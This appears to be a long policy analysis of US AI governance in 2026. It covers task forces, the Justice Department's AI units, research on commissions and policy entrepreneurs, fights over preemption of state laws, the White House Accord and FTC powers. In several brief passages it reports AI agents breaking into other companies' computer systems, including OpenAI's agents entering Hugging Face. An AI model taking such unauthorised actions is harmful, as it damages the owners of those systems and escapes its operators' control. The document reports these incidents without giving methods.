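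By the next known meeting, on 12 November, the emphasis had moved from threats to incentives. Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The participants also discussed how banks, energy companies and others could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* cites a Bloomberg report in which an unnamed official said the task force had urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, and perhaps longer.

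There is a good argument for this change, because a company that expects punishment has a reason to stay quiet, and OpenAI and other companies had often disclosed their agents' break-ins weeks or months late. But the task force could only urge leniency, because each agency decides how to enforce its own laws. A promise by federal agencies also would not normally stop a state or an injured customer from suing. The companies' existing protection came from Congress. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields businesses that share information about digital threats, but it was due to lapse in early December unless renewed.

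On 3 December members of the force met the six companies that had signed the accord. Besides appointing external auditors, the companies agreed to announce by the end of the year how they would monitor whether their models enter computer systems in unexpected ways, CNA reported. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the same date. These commitments are the force's most specific results. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has named an auditor, but they may not learn what the auditor found.

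The task force had not published its report or a protocol for reporting incidents by that meeting. In mid-November, IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* noted that the administration had not announced any mandatory reporting either.

### The Justice Department's two task forces

On 9 January 2026 Pam Bondi, then attorney general, announced the AI Litigation Task Force, which Trump had ordered the month before to challenge state AI laws. The task force needed less cooperation from others than most temporary bodies do, because the Justice Department already had lawyers and the authority to sue, and a state cannot refuse to be sued. It still had to persuade a judge to strike down any state law it challenged.

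The task force kept its separate role for about nine months. In a memorandum of 13 October, which the department made public on 5 November, it established a wider Super Intelligence Task Force with six functions, as the National Law Review describes:

- organising the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI;
- preventing its offices from interfering with each other's investigations;
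- recommending enforcement priorities;
- serving as the main contact with Clayton's group;
- "incorporating the work" of the January task force and coordinating civil suits that the department brings;
- drafting guidance on prosecutions and companies' compliance, and advising on legislation.

The effort against state laws thus became part of the department's general work on AI. The phrase "incorporating the work" does not make clear whether the January group continues as a unit within the new one. Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, and Stephen Weiss, an associate deputy attorney general, lead the new body for Todd Blanche, who is now attorney general. Representatives of the FBI and the department's National Security Division also sit on it.

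The memorandum also lets the task force track AI cases across the country. If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they seek to open an investigation involving AI, and again before they seek charges or settle. The *National Law Review* article finds no express requirement that the task force approve the case, but predicts that notification will tend to slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to argue their side, beyond the local prosecutor's office.

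That prediction is reasonable given who receives the notices. Woodward holds one of the most senior posts in the department, and a prosecutor who hears that he has doubts about a case may well wait. The attorney general could already intervene in almost any federal prosecution, but the memorandum gives him and his deputies early information, so they can intervene before a case becomes public. They could use it to stop two offices from charging the same hacker or to protect a company the president likes, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

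### A commission that Congress created

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018, through the annual defence authorisation act, and allowed it up to $10 million of Defense Department money. Leaders of congressional committees chose 12 of the 15 members, and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the other three. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chairman, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice-chairman.

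The commission had no power over companies or agencies, so its staff concentrated on making its advice easy to adopt. They issued recommendations in batches during 2020, while Congress was writing its next defence act. The 756-page final report, published in March 2021, included draft text for bills. The commission closed that October. It had been more open than Clayton's group, partly because the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued it and a federal judge ruled that it had to comply with the laws on public records and open meetings.

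Any total of the commission's recommendations that became law depends on how one counts partial adoption and how much credit the commission deserves for ideas that others were also promoting, so individual cases are more informative. The defence act that took effect on 1 January 2021 made the head of the Pentagon's AI centre report to the deputy defence secretary, after the commission had urged a higher reporting line. The same act followed the advice of the commission, itself a temporary body, by setting up a temporary task force to plan shared computing power for academic researchers, which several universities had also supported.

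The commission also called for a 40 per cent tax credit for building chip factories. Congress approved a 25 per cent credit, alongside large subsidies, in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, though chip companies and senators had been working on the idea independently. Congress did not create the academy the commission wanted for training government technologists, or raise civilian spending on AI research to the proposed $32 billion a year by 2026.

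Congress was more willing to adopt proposals it could add to a bill that was going to pass anyway than proposals that required a new institution or years of spending. The measures it enacted outlived the commission because they gave an agency a legal duty or an appropriation.

### What researchers have found about commissions and czars

In *Blue Ribbons, Black Boxes* (2004), the political scientist Amy Zegart disputed the common view that presidents appoint commissions mainly to avoid decisions. She classified commissions by purpose. Agenda commissions aim to win public support for a policy, information commissions give officials facts or ideas they lack, and "political constellation" commissions bring rival interests to an agreement. By her scheme, the science council's risk study is meant to inform officials, while Clayton's planned talks with consumers, religious organisations and companies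 look more like an attempt to reach agreement.

In *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), Jordan Tama compared about 50 national security commissions, from the Reagan presidency to that of George W. Bush, by how far the government adopted their proposals. He also used interviews and case studies. He found that commissions had more effect when a crisis had prompted their creation and when their mandate was narrow. Those that the executive created also did better than those that Congress created, partly because they tended to finish sooner and their members tended to agree more.

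Two cases illustrate how a crisis can lead Congress to adopt a commission's advice. Early in 2001 the Hart-Rudman Commission proposed a national agency for homeland security, and the government largely ignored it. After the attacks that September, Congress took up the idea, creating the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002. The 9/11 Commission published its report in July 2004, and by December Congress had followed its advice to create the post of director of national intelligence. Clayton now holds that permanent post while also chairing a temporary body.

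A commission's effect is hard to separate from that of the crisis behind it, because governments are more willing to change policy after a disaster whether or not they appoint a panel. Tama argues that a crisis creates demand for reform without settling which reform, and that a panel of respected people from both parties can then supply a proposal that politicians find safe to support. This fits the 9/11 Commission well, but there are too few cases to rule out other explanations statistically.

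The Super Intelligence Force has mixed prospects under Tama's conditions. The executive created it after a series of alarming incidents, but its mandate is very broad. It also lacks the independence that gave Tama's commissions much of their credibility, because its leaders are serving officials whom Trump can dismiss. Tama's results may therefore apply better to the science council's study than to Clayton's report.

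*Czars in the White House* (2015), by Justin Vaughn and José Villalobos, is the main study of czars. It compares the records of individual czars across several presidencies and policy areas, and concludes that presidents use them to manage problems that cross departmental lines. Czars' results varied with the president's support and their control over their area. Because the study relies on historical cases, it can explain why particular czars did well or badly but cannot give a general success rate.

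Tom Ridge's experience shows how hard it can be for a White House adviser to make departments cooperate. President Bush made him homeland security adviser in October 2001, with an office in the White House and frequent access to the president. When Ridge proposed combining the agencies that guarded the border, the departments that ran them objected, and he could not overrule them. Most of those agencies moved only after Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, which Ridge led as its first secretary.

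### Coordination or delay

Supporters of a body like Clayton's can point out that federal work on AI is spread among the NSA, CAISI, BIS, the FTC and the Justice Department. A company whose AI agent has broken into someone else's network might not know which agency to call. A single reporting channel would help even if reporting were voluntary, and a group that includes the heads or senior officials of these agencies can design one faster than each agency could alone.

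Critics say presidents appoint task forces to be seen acting while they put off a choice. Kenneth Kitts made a version of this argument in *Presidential Commissions and National Security* (2006), using case studies from Pearl Harbor onwards to show presidents using commissions to limit political damage. Two Democratic members of Congress made similar criticisms of Clayton's group. Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity, according to the Hindustan Times article on its launch.

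Whether the group has delayed anything depends on what Trump would have done without it. He had rejected calls for more regulation before he created it, so the alternative may have been no federal action. If so, the companies' dates for auditors and internal controls are a small gain. The case that the group causes delay is stronger for Congress, because members who are unsure about a reporting law can say they are waiting for Clayton's recommendations, and the group's deadline falls after the old Congress has adjourned.

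The best test of the task force is how it handles a legal duty to report incidents, because the issue is in its reported charter and it cannot settle the matter alone. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and could pass such a law whatever Clayton recommends, though Trump could veto it. If Clayton recommends a duty and Trump asks Congress to enact it, the task force's four months will have produced something that voluntary talks could not. An extension of the deadline, or a report that calls for further study, would support the critics.

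## Informal networks and policy entrepreneurs

Clayton's task force has a charter, appointed leaders and a deadline. Several of the people who did most to shape AI policy in 2026 had none of these and relied on being able to call the president or someone close to him.

An informal network gives people access to decision-makers, while a policy entrepreneur is a person who spends time, money or reputation to get a proposal adopted. A chief executive who phones the president to complain about a draft order has access, but he may have no policy of his own to offer. A state legislator can be a policy entrepreneur without that access, spending years on one bill and never meeting a president.

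### Kingdon and Mintrom on how proposals succeed

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of policy entrepreneurs in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He asked why officials take up some subjects and neglect others, and answered that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. A disaster or a worrying statistic draws attention to a problem. Specialists work on proposals, often for years before anyone wants them. Politics shifts with elections, appointments and the public mood. A proposal has its best chance when a problem is pressing, a solution is ready and the politics are favourable, a moment Kingdon called a "policy window". Windows tend to close quickly, so a policy entrepreneur has to connect the solution to the problem while there is time.

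Kingdon based this on 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government between 1976 and 1979, and on 23 case studies, mainly in health and transport. He judged entrepreneurs to be very or somewhat important in 15 cases and unimportant in three. The method's weakness is that a policy window is much easier to recognise after a law has passed than before.

Michael Mintrom partly addressed this problem by comparing places with and without an entrepreneur. In *Policy Entrepreneurs and the Diffusion of Innovation* (1997), he surveyed education specialists across the American states to learn where someone was promoting school choice, which lets parents choose among publicly funded schools. Legislatures in states with such a person were more likely both to consider the idea and to adopt it, even after he allowed for influences such as opposition from teachers' unions. Some doubt remains,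 because specialists may notice an advocate more readily where the idea is already doing well. In a 1998 article with Sandra Vergari, Mintrom also found that entrepreneurs who were more active in policy networks were more likely to reach their goals.

Michael Mintrom and Phillipa Norman summarised what successful policy entrepreneurs do. They read the political setting well, define a problem so that others see a stake in it, build teams, and lead by example, for instance by trying an idea on a small scale. The list comes from earlier studies, many of them about successes, so it is less useful for explaining why people who did the same things failed.

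Mintrom studied laws, and many of Kingdon's cases also depended on Congress. Access to the president should matter more for an executive order than for a law, because an order needs only the president's signature while a law needs the consent of many people.

### The order Trump did not sign

In May 2026 the conditions for a federal review of frontier models seemed good. The problem it would address was Mythos, an Anthropic model so capable at hacking that the company had limited its release. CAISI offered a solution, since it already tested models under voluntary agreements. Officials from several departments had spent weeks negotiating a draft order, and Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured voluntary review, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). The White House invited the leaders of five companies to a signing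 on 21 May. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

Most accounts credit David Sacks with derailing the executive order. He had left his post as AI czar in March, though CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* puts his departure in May. Sacks had attended briefings on the draft that week and had reportedly signaled that he would not oppose it. He then took his objections to Trump, on Wednesday night in some accounts and on Thursday morning in others. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to the president around the same time, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks reportedly argued that the companies were already cooperating, that a review would slow them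 down while China caught up, and that a later administration could make the review compulsory.

Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. His reasons resemble Sacks's, but he may have held them already. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation". Another possible reason, which Politico reported and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* repeats, is that some chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies. The strongest evidence for Sacks's influence is a *Wall Street Journal* report, republished as Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. In it, people familiar with the matter say that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, told others that Sacks had persuaded Trump in a last-minute call. Wiles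 was in a good position to know, though she had also wanted the order signed.

Trump signed a revised order 12 days later, after Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged him to. The draft that Gizmodo published in full allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to trusted partners. Early press reports had described the 90 days as a minimum. The signed order cut the maximum to 30 days, though the lobbying firm BGR notes that some in the industry had wanted 14. The one other notable change BGR found was that officials now had to consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, whereas the draft had named only the director. The draft already gave the NSA director the power to designate covered models.

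Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had delayed the order but lost the larger argument, because Trump signed nearly the same document. That is a fair reading of the text, but the cut to 30 days could matter because it gives testers a third of the time to find a dangerous ability.

Other Trump supporters had tried to move him in the opposite direction. Days before the planned signing, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 others published a letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, 79 per cent of Republican voters also favoured government testing before release. The signed order contained no compulsory test. A few private calls seem to have influenced Trump more than the letter did, although the callers had an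 easier task because they were asking him to leave things as they were.

### Who had influence in June 2026

By mid-June the group around the president had changed again. Sacks had stepped back from daily work, and Sriram Krishnan, the other main author of Trump's early AI policy, was about to leave. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* named five officials who now held influence.

| Official | Post | Reported role in June 2026 |
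|---|---|---|
| Howard Lutnick | Commerce secretary | Signed the export-control letter to Anthropic; led talks at the G7 summit on access to advanced models |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Heard Amazon's concerns about Anthropic; had the trust of private companies |
| Susie Wiles | White House chief of staff | Took up Bessent's worries about banks; helped reopen contact with Anthropic |
| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director | Held technical meetings in Washington; was about to lose his head of policy |
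| Ryan Baasch | National Economic Council aide | Continued Sacks and Krishnan's work, including on overriding state AI laws |

Lutnick is the only one of the five whose reported influence came from using a statutory power over AI companies. Some in the administration had doubted that he understood his department's powers, but the letter restored his standing within days. Bessent did not oversee AI testing, but he was responsible for the financial system, which Mythos seemed to threaten, and executives trusted him.

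Bessent's role led to a dispute with Cairncross, whose office Congress had created to advise the president on cybersecurity. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. People in the industry also had doubts about the Treasury, and one told Axios in May that its expertise in software flaws was unclear. The June order still put the Treasury in charge of forming the clearinghouse for such flaws. The dispute seems to have been about who should lead, because by September the *Journal* described both men as pressing Trump for more scrutiny of AI companies.

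A map like this soon goes out of date. In October, Trump put Clayton, who is not on it, in charge of coordinating AI policy.

### Sacks's part-time post and his investments

As czar, Sacks was a "special government employee", a category Congress created in 1962 for people who work for the government for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. These employees may keep private jobs, which makes it easier to recruit specialists who would not give up a career for a public salary.

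The criminal law on conflicts of interest still applies to them, and it bars an official from working on a particular matter that would affect his own finances. The official who appointed him can waive the ban after deciding that the interest is too small to be likely to affect his work. In 2025 the White House gave Sacks waivers for cryptocurrency and for AI, citing the assets he had sold or was selling. A waiver lets an official legally do the work while keeping his remaining investments. The Office of Government Ethics required Sacks's venture firm to sell some but not all of its AI holdings, according to the *Journal*, and the firm still has stakes in SpaceX and many AI start-ups.

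Sacks left the post to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and kept his access to Trump. Press accounts do not make clear whether he called in May as the council's co-chair or as a private investor, which matters because the conflict-of-interest law covers only official work.

The Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, accuses Sacks in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) of steering policy to the industry's benefit. Some administration officials were worried enough to research privately whether he could profit from blocking regulation. His investments give him a motive, but they do not prove that he acted on it. He has argued publicly for a light touch throughout, and might have taken the same position without the investments. He told CBS News that companies must make their products safe or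 "step aside for people who can do that", and he says existing laws on fraud and product liability are largely sufficient.

### Expertise and speed, capture and secrecy

The White House defends the president's calls with technology leaders as a source of expert advice. In Basu (2026), *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, White House spokesman Kush Desai said that Trump listens to many experts and that his openness to the industry had widened America's technological lead. The lead has many other possible causes, but the companies do know things the government needs to know. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. With 90-day reviews, CAISI might have had to examine all six at once. Someone who knew the release schedules could reasonably have asked for a shorter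 period.

Access can also lead to capture, in which government policy comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. In May, Anthropic and OpenAI accepted the voluntary review, while the heads of Meta and xAI reportedly lobbied against it, so Trump's late callers represented only part of the industry. Donations do not fully explain why the opponents succeeded. Trump dropped the order although OpenAI supported it and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to Trump and groups linked to him.

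The same thing happened in August, on a larger question. Demis Hassabis, chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, proposed an industry-funded body to set safety standards, much as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority does for stockbrokers. Hassabis fits the definition of a policy entrepreneur well, because he had a worked-out model from another industry and the problem was plain after OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July. Many executives liked the idea, but Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang separately told Trump that they did not, partly because they feared that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would dominate the body. That was a serious objection, since large companies that control such a body can write rules that keep rivals out. Trump did not agree to the plan.

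In both cases the people with access stopped something, which is usually easier than getting something adopted. A new body needs a design, money, members and perhaps a statute. Its sponsor has to keep the president's support until these are in place, while an opponent has to change the president's mind only once.

Secrecy makes these decisions hard to correct. When an agency proposes a rule, anyone can read and answer Meta's or Anthropic's comments. In May, officials who had negotiated the order for weeks did not know that Sacks was calling the president, so they could not reply to him. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a 90-day review had real drawbacks and that a voluntary scheme might become compulsory. They object that the White House had no reliable process for weighing such points, which left policy dependent on whoever had spoken to Trump most recently. They also warn that without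 an order, officials would still intervene, but case by case and without stable rules, and they conclude that stability would have to come from Congress. Frazier had an interest in the outcome because he had proposed a similar review with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser.

### One proposal in several forms: overriding state AI laws

The campaign to override state AI laws through federal preemption shows how far access to the president can advance a proposal that needs Congress. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law, so Congress can replace state rules with a national standard or forbid states to regulate at all.

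In 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute suggested a pause on new AI rules, which he called a "learning period". In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into their budget bill. They had a proposal ready and a bill likely to pass, but Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties objected to the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, gave up on a compromise and moved to strike the ban, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to one.

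The idea of overriding state AI laws survived, partly because its supporters had posts in the White House. In Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, Trump ordered lawsuits through the AI Litigation Task Force and told officials to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. He also told Sacks and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to draft a proposal for Congress. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objected that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). He was right about the law, and the order did not repeal any state laws.

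| Date | Measure | Effect on state AI laws | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ban in the budget bill | None enforceable for ten years, with exceptions | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Lawsuits and loss of some federal money | States kept legislating |
| March 2026 | White House framework | A national standard would replace many of them | Congress had not enacted it |
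| June 2026 | House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Preemption for three years | The two introduced another bill in July |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | No new duties on developers in three areas | Trahan was rewriting it |
| November 2026 | Trahan's revision | Only weaker laws would give way | Full text unpublished |

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the June draft by Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their July bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. After the Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan proposed a federal "floor" that would leave stricter state laws in force, which removed most of what the industry had wanted from the bill. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed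 to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, makes the industry's case for a national standard. He argues that states may define AI products differently and that small companies may leave a state rather than pay to comply. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on CCIA's assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption the economist expects.

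The campaign may have had some effect even without a statute. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a milder one based on notices to consumers, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. But Colorado's legislators were already trying to soften the law before Trump's order, so the lawsuits were at most one cause. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law the same spring, despite CCIA's request for a veto.

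### The state legislators on the other side

As a California state senator, Scott Wiener made the opposite proposal, that states should require frontier developers to manage their risks. His first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than the danger of their use. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice.

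The experts' June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener amended a new bill, SB 53, to match. SB 53 drops the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and instead requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

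Wiener did several of the things on Mintrom and Norman's list. He adjusted to what the governor would accept, described the problem as a lack of information, and worked with a coalition of advocacy groups. Unlike Sacks, he also had a vote in a legislature that could enact his proposal. In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes followed a similar course with the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law, then signed it in December 2025, the week after Trump's order against state AI laws.

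In Utah, a conservative state, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia tried to pass a bill, HB 286, that closely resembled SB 53. It applied to anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations, reserved its strictest duties for companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more, and set a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the senate.

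Despite the White House's opposition, Fiefia defeated a sitting Republican senator in a June primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, though voters may have chosen him for reasons unrelated to that opposition. The same month he joined 202 other state lawmakers in a letter against a three-year freeze on state AI laws. Keith reports that Fiefia plans to bring his bill back in 2027.

The threshold of 10^26 operations shows how a proposal can outlast its first sponsor. President Biden used it in his 2023 executive order. After Trump rescinded that order, the threshold survived in California's law, and Fiefia, Obernolte and Trahan later put it in their bills.

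### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence at a White House meeting. The signing came 17 days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to pace its development of frontier models, and not long after Trump declined Hassabis's plan for a standards body.

Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and others attended but did not sign. Each signatory company agreed to:

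- monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and prevent them from breaking into other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and fixing them if they do not;
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the process.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. The text, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

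The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its word. Trump called it "morally binding", and the law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), found no formal enforcement mechanism. The signatories disagreed about what should follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei described the accord as only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. Each company chooses its own auditor, which gives an auditor who depends on the company for the next contract a reason to be lenient. Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang, who had opposed a common standards body, all signed the accord.

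Dealing directly with the companies had advantages. Trump obtained commitments from six rivals at a single meeting, whereas Congress had debated AI laws for years without passing one for frontier models. The accord also includes an outside audit, which SB 53 does not require, and its text is public, unlike that of the June framework for testing models.

The FTC may be able to enforce the accord indirectly. It can sue a company that deceives consumers by breaking a public promise, and has often done so over privacy policies. No court has decided whether a pledge made beside the president counts as a promise to consumers, and the accord's loose wording gives a company plenty of room to argue that it complied. California's rule is clearer. Under SB 53, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework.

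## What a standing regulator adds

A company that skips the outside audit it promised in the White House Accord breaks no law. If Congress made the audit a legal duty and had a standing regulator enforce it, officials could demand the audit report, question the company's staff and ask a court to penalise the company if it refused. Supporters of a regulator for frontier AI also claim that its staff would build up expertise, its procedures would expose mistakes, and its rules would let companies plan, though each claim holds for only some agencies.

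### Four claims about regulators

An agency that examined every frontier model for ten years would see patterns that no single developer could see, and it would keep its files when a president left office. Clayton's task force has 120 days and relies mostly on other people's knowledge. But AI companies can hire away the specialists an agency has trained, because they pay far more than the government does. Critics add that an official who hopes for an industry job may go easy on the industry before leaving.

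Ed deHaan and three other accounting researchers tested that fear in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). They followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. The results mostly fit the view that lawyers pursued their cases hard to show future employers their skill, although there were some signs of leniency among those based in Washington. But someone who tests AI models under a secrecy agreement has less chance to impress an employer by being strict, because their work isn't public in the way a lawyer's court record is.

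An agency has to publish its reasons for a decision and a court can check them, so a bad decision can be exposed. In 1981 the federal highway safety agency cancelled a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Insurers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the agency had never explained why it did not just require airbags. Nobody could have sued Trump on those grounds for dropping the draft AI order in May 2026, since a president does not have to give the public reasons.

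The drawback of a standing regulator is delay. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst found in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, after losing in court in the 1970s, largely turned from writing safety standards to ordering recalls, which are easier to defend but come after the cars are on the road. Scholars call this retreat "ossification". Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee later examined decades of federal rules and concluded that it was less common than many lawyers believed. But even if an agency finishes a rule in a year or two, several generations of AI models may have been released in the meantime.

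A published rule also lets companies plan. In May 2026 developers did not know whether officials would want a model for 90 days, 30 days or not at all, and smaller developers still cannot read the framework that resulted. But rules go out of date, and companies then plan around an old problem. When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, ChatGPT's release was 19 months away and the draft had no separate duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added those duties during the negotiations and let the Commission adjust the computing threshold for the most heavily regulated models without a new law. Congress could give a US regulator similar power, though after *Loper Bright* judges might read it narrowly.

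A standing regulator's clearest advantage over a task force is its power to enforce rules, but that power also gives companies a reason to capture it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it can keep out competitors. Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang made much the same complaint about Hassabis's proposed standards body. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), think scholars diagnose capture too easily, often just because an industry liked the outcome. They ask for evidence that the industry itself pushed policy away from the public interest. The risk of capture is in any case a poor argument for relying on the president's informal network, where companies have the same motives and fewer people can see what they asked for.

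### When a president should let an agency decide

In *Delegating Powers* (1999), the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran used a simple model to explain why Congress writes some decisions into law and leaves others to the executive. The same reasoning applies to a president choosing whether to decide a matter personally or leave it to an agency.

Suppose a policy's outcome is a point on a line, and the president wants it to be 0. The outcome is the policy he chooses plus a shock he cannot foresee, such as how dangerous the next models turn out to be. The shock averages zero and has variance V, which measures how uncertain he is. His loss is the square of the outcome's distance from 0, so doubling the distance quadruples his loss.

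If the president decides alone, his best policy is 0. The outcome then equals the shock, and his average loss is V, the shock's variance. An agency that knows the shock can cancel it exactly, but it will steer the outcome to the point it prefers, b, so the president loses b² every time. He should delegate when b² is less than V.

With V = 3, he loses 3 if he decides alone. He loses only 1 if he delegates to an agency at b = 1, but he loses 4 if the agency is at b = 2, so in that case he should keep the decision, however expert the agency is.

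Real agencies have only part of the information they need. If an agency removes a share k of the variance, the president's loss becomes b² + (1 − k)V. Delegation then reduces the president's loss only when b² is less than kV.

| Who decides | b | k | President's loss when V = 3 | Better than deciding alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | – | – | 3 | – |
| Fully informed agency | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
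| Fully informed agency with distant aims | 2 | 1 | 4 | No |
| Agency with half the knowledge | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Agency that has lost most of its experts | 1 | 0.2 | 3.4 | No |
| Loyal task force with little expertise | 0 | 0.2 | 2.4 | Yes |

Lost expertise can therefore reverse the choice even if the agency's aims stay the same. With b = 1, the turning point comes when k falls to one third. In the last row, a loyal group that knows little leaves this president slightly better off than an agency that knows much more but has different aims, which is one reason presidents like task forces.

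The numbers measure the president's loss rather than the public's. A president who underrates a danger would count an agency's more cautious view as a loss, even though that view might be the best reason to have the agency. The numbers also leave out time. An agency that takes until a year after a model's release to understand it may remove very little of the uncertainty that mattered.

Epstein and O'Halloran compared the model with major laws that Congress passed after the Second World War. Congress gave the executive less discretion when the president belonged to the other party, which fits the model if b was larger then. In 2027, Democrats will control both chambers and Trump will control the agencies, so Democrats will have more reason to write specific duties for AI developers into a statute than to give an agency broad power.

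### What the FTC can do to an AI company

The FTC's main power over frontier AI developers comes from section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it would mislead a reasonable customer about something important. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC cannot license AI models.

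The FTC has extended these words to new technology before. After hackers repeatedly broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computers, the agency sued Wyndham for protecting guests' data badly, and in 2015 a federal appeals court agreed that poor security could be an unfair practice. By the same logic, the FTC could argue that an AI developer's weak safeguards are an unfair practice if its agents break into computers.

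Officials have two main ways to compel a company to provide information. If they suspect a breach of the law, they can send a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for documents or testimony. For a general study, they can order written reports under section 6(b) of the act without suspecting anyone of a breach. According to National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders*, the recipient of either may ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw it, and the FTC can sue a company that ignores a 6(b) order. In 2024 the agency used 6(b) orders to study partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI.

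The FTC's power to punish is weaker, because it usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It must first obtain an order telling the company what to do, and can then seek penalties if the company disobeys. Facebook accepted such an order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it. The agency can also write general rules on unfair practices, but Congress requires steps beyond ordinary notice and comment, so an FTC rule on AI agents would probably take years.

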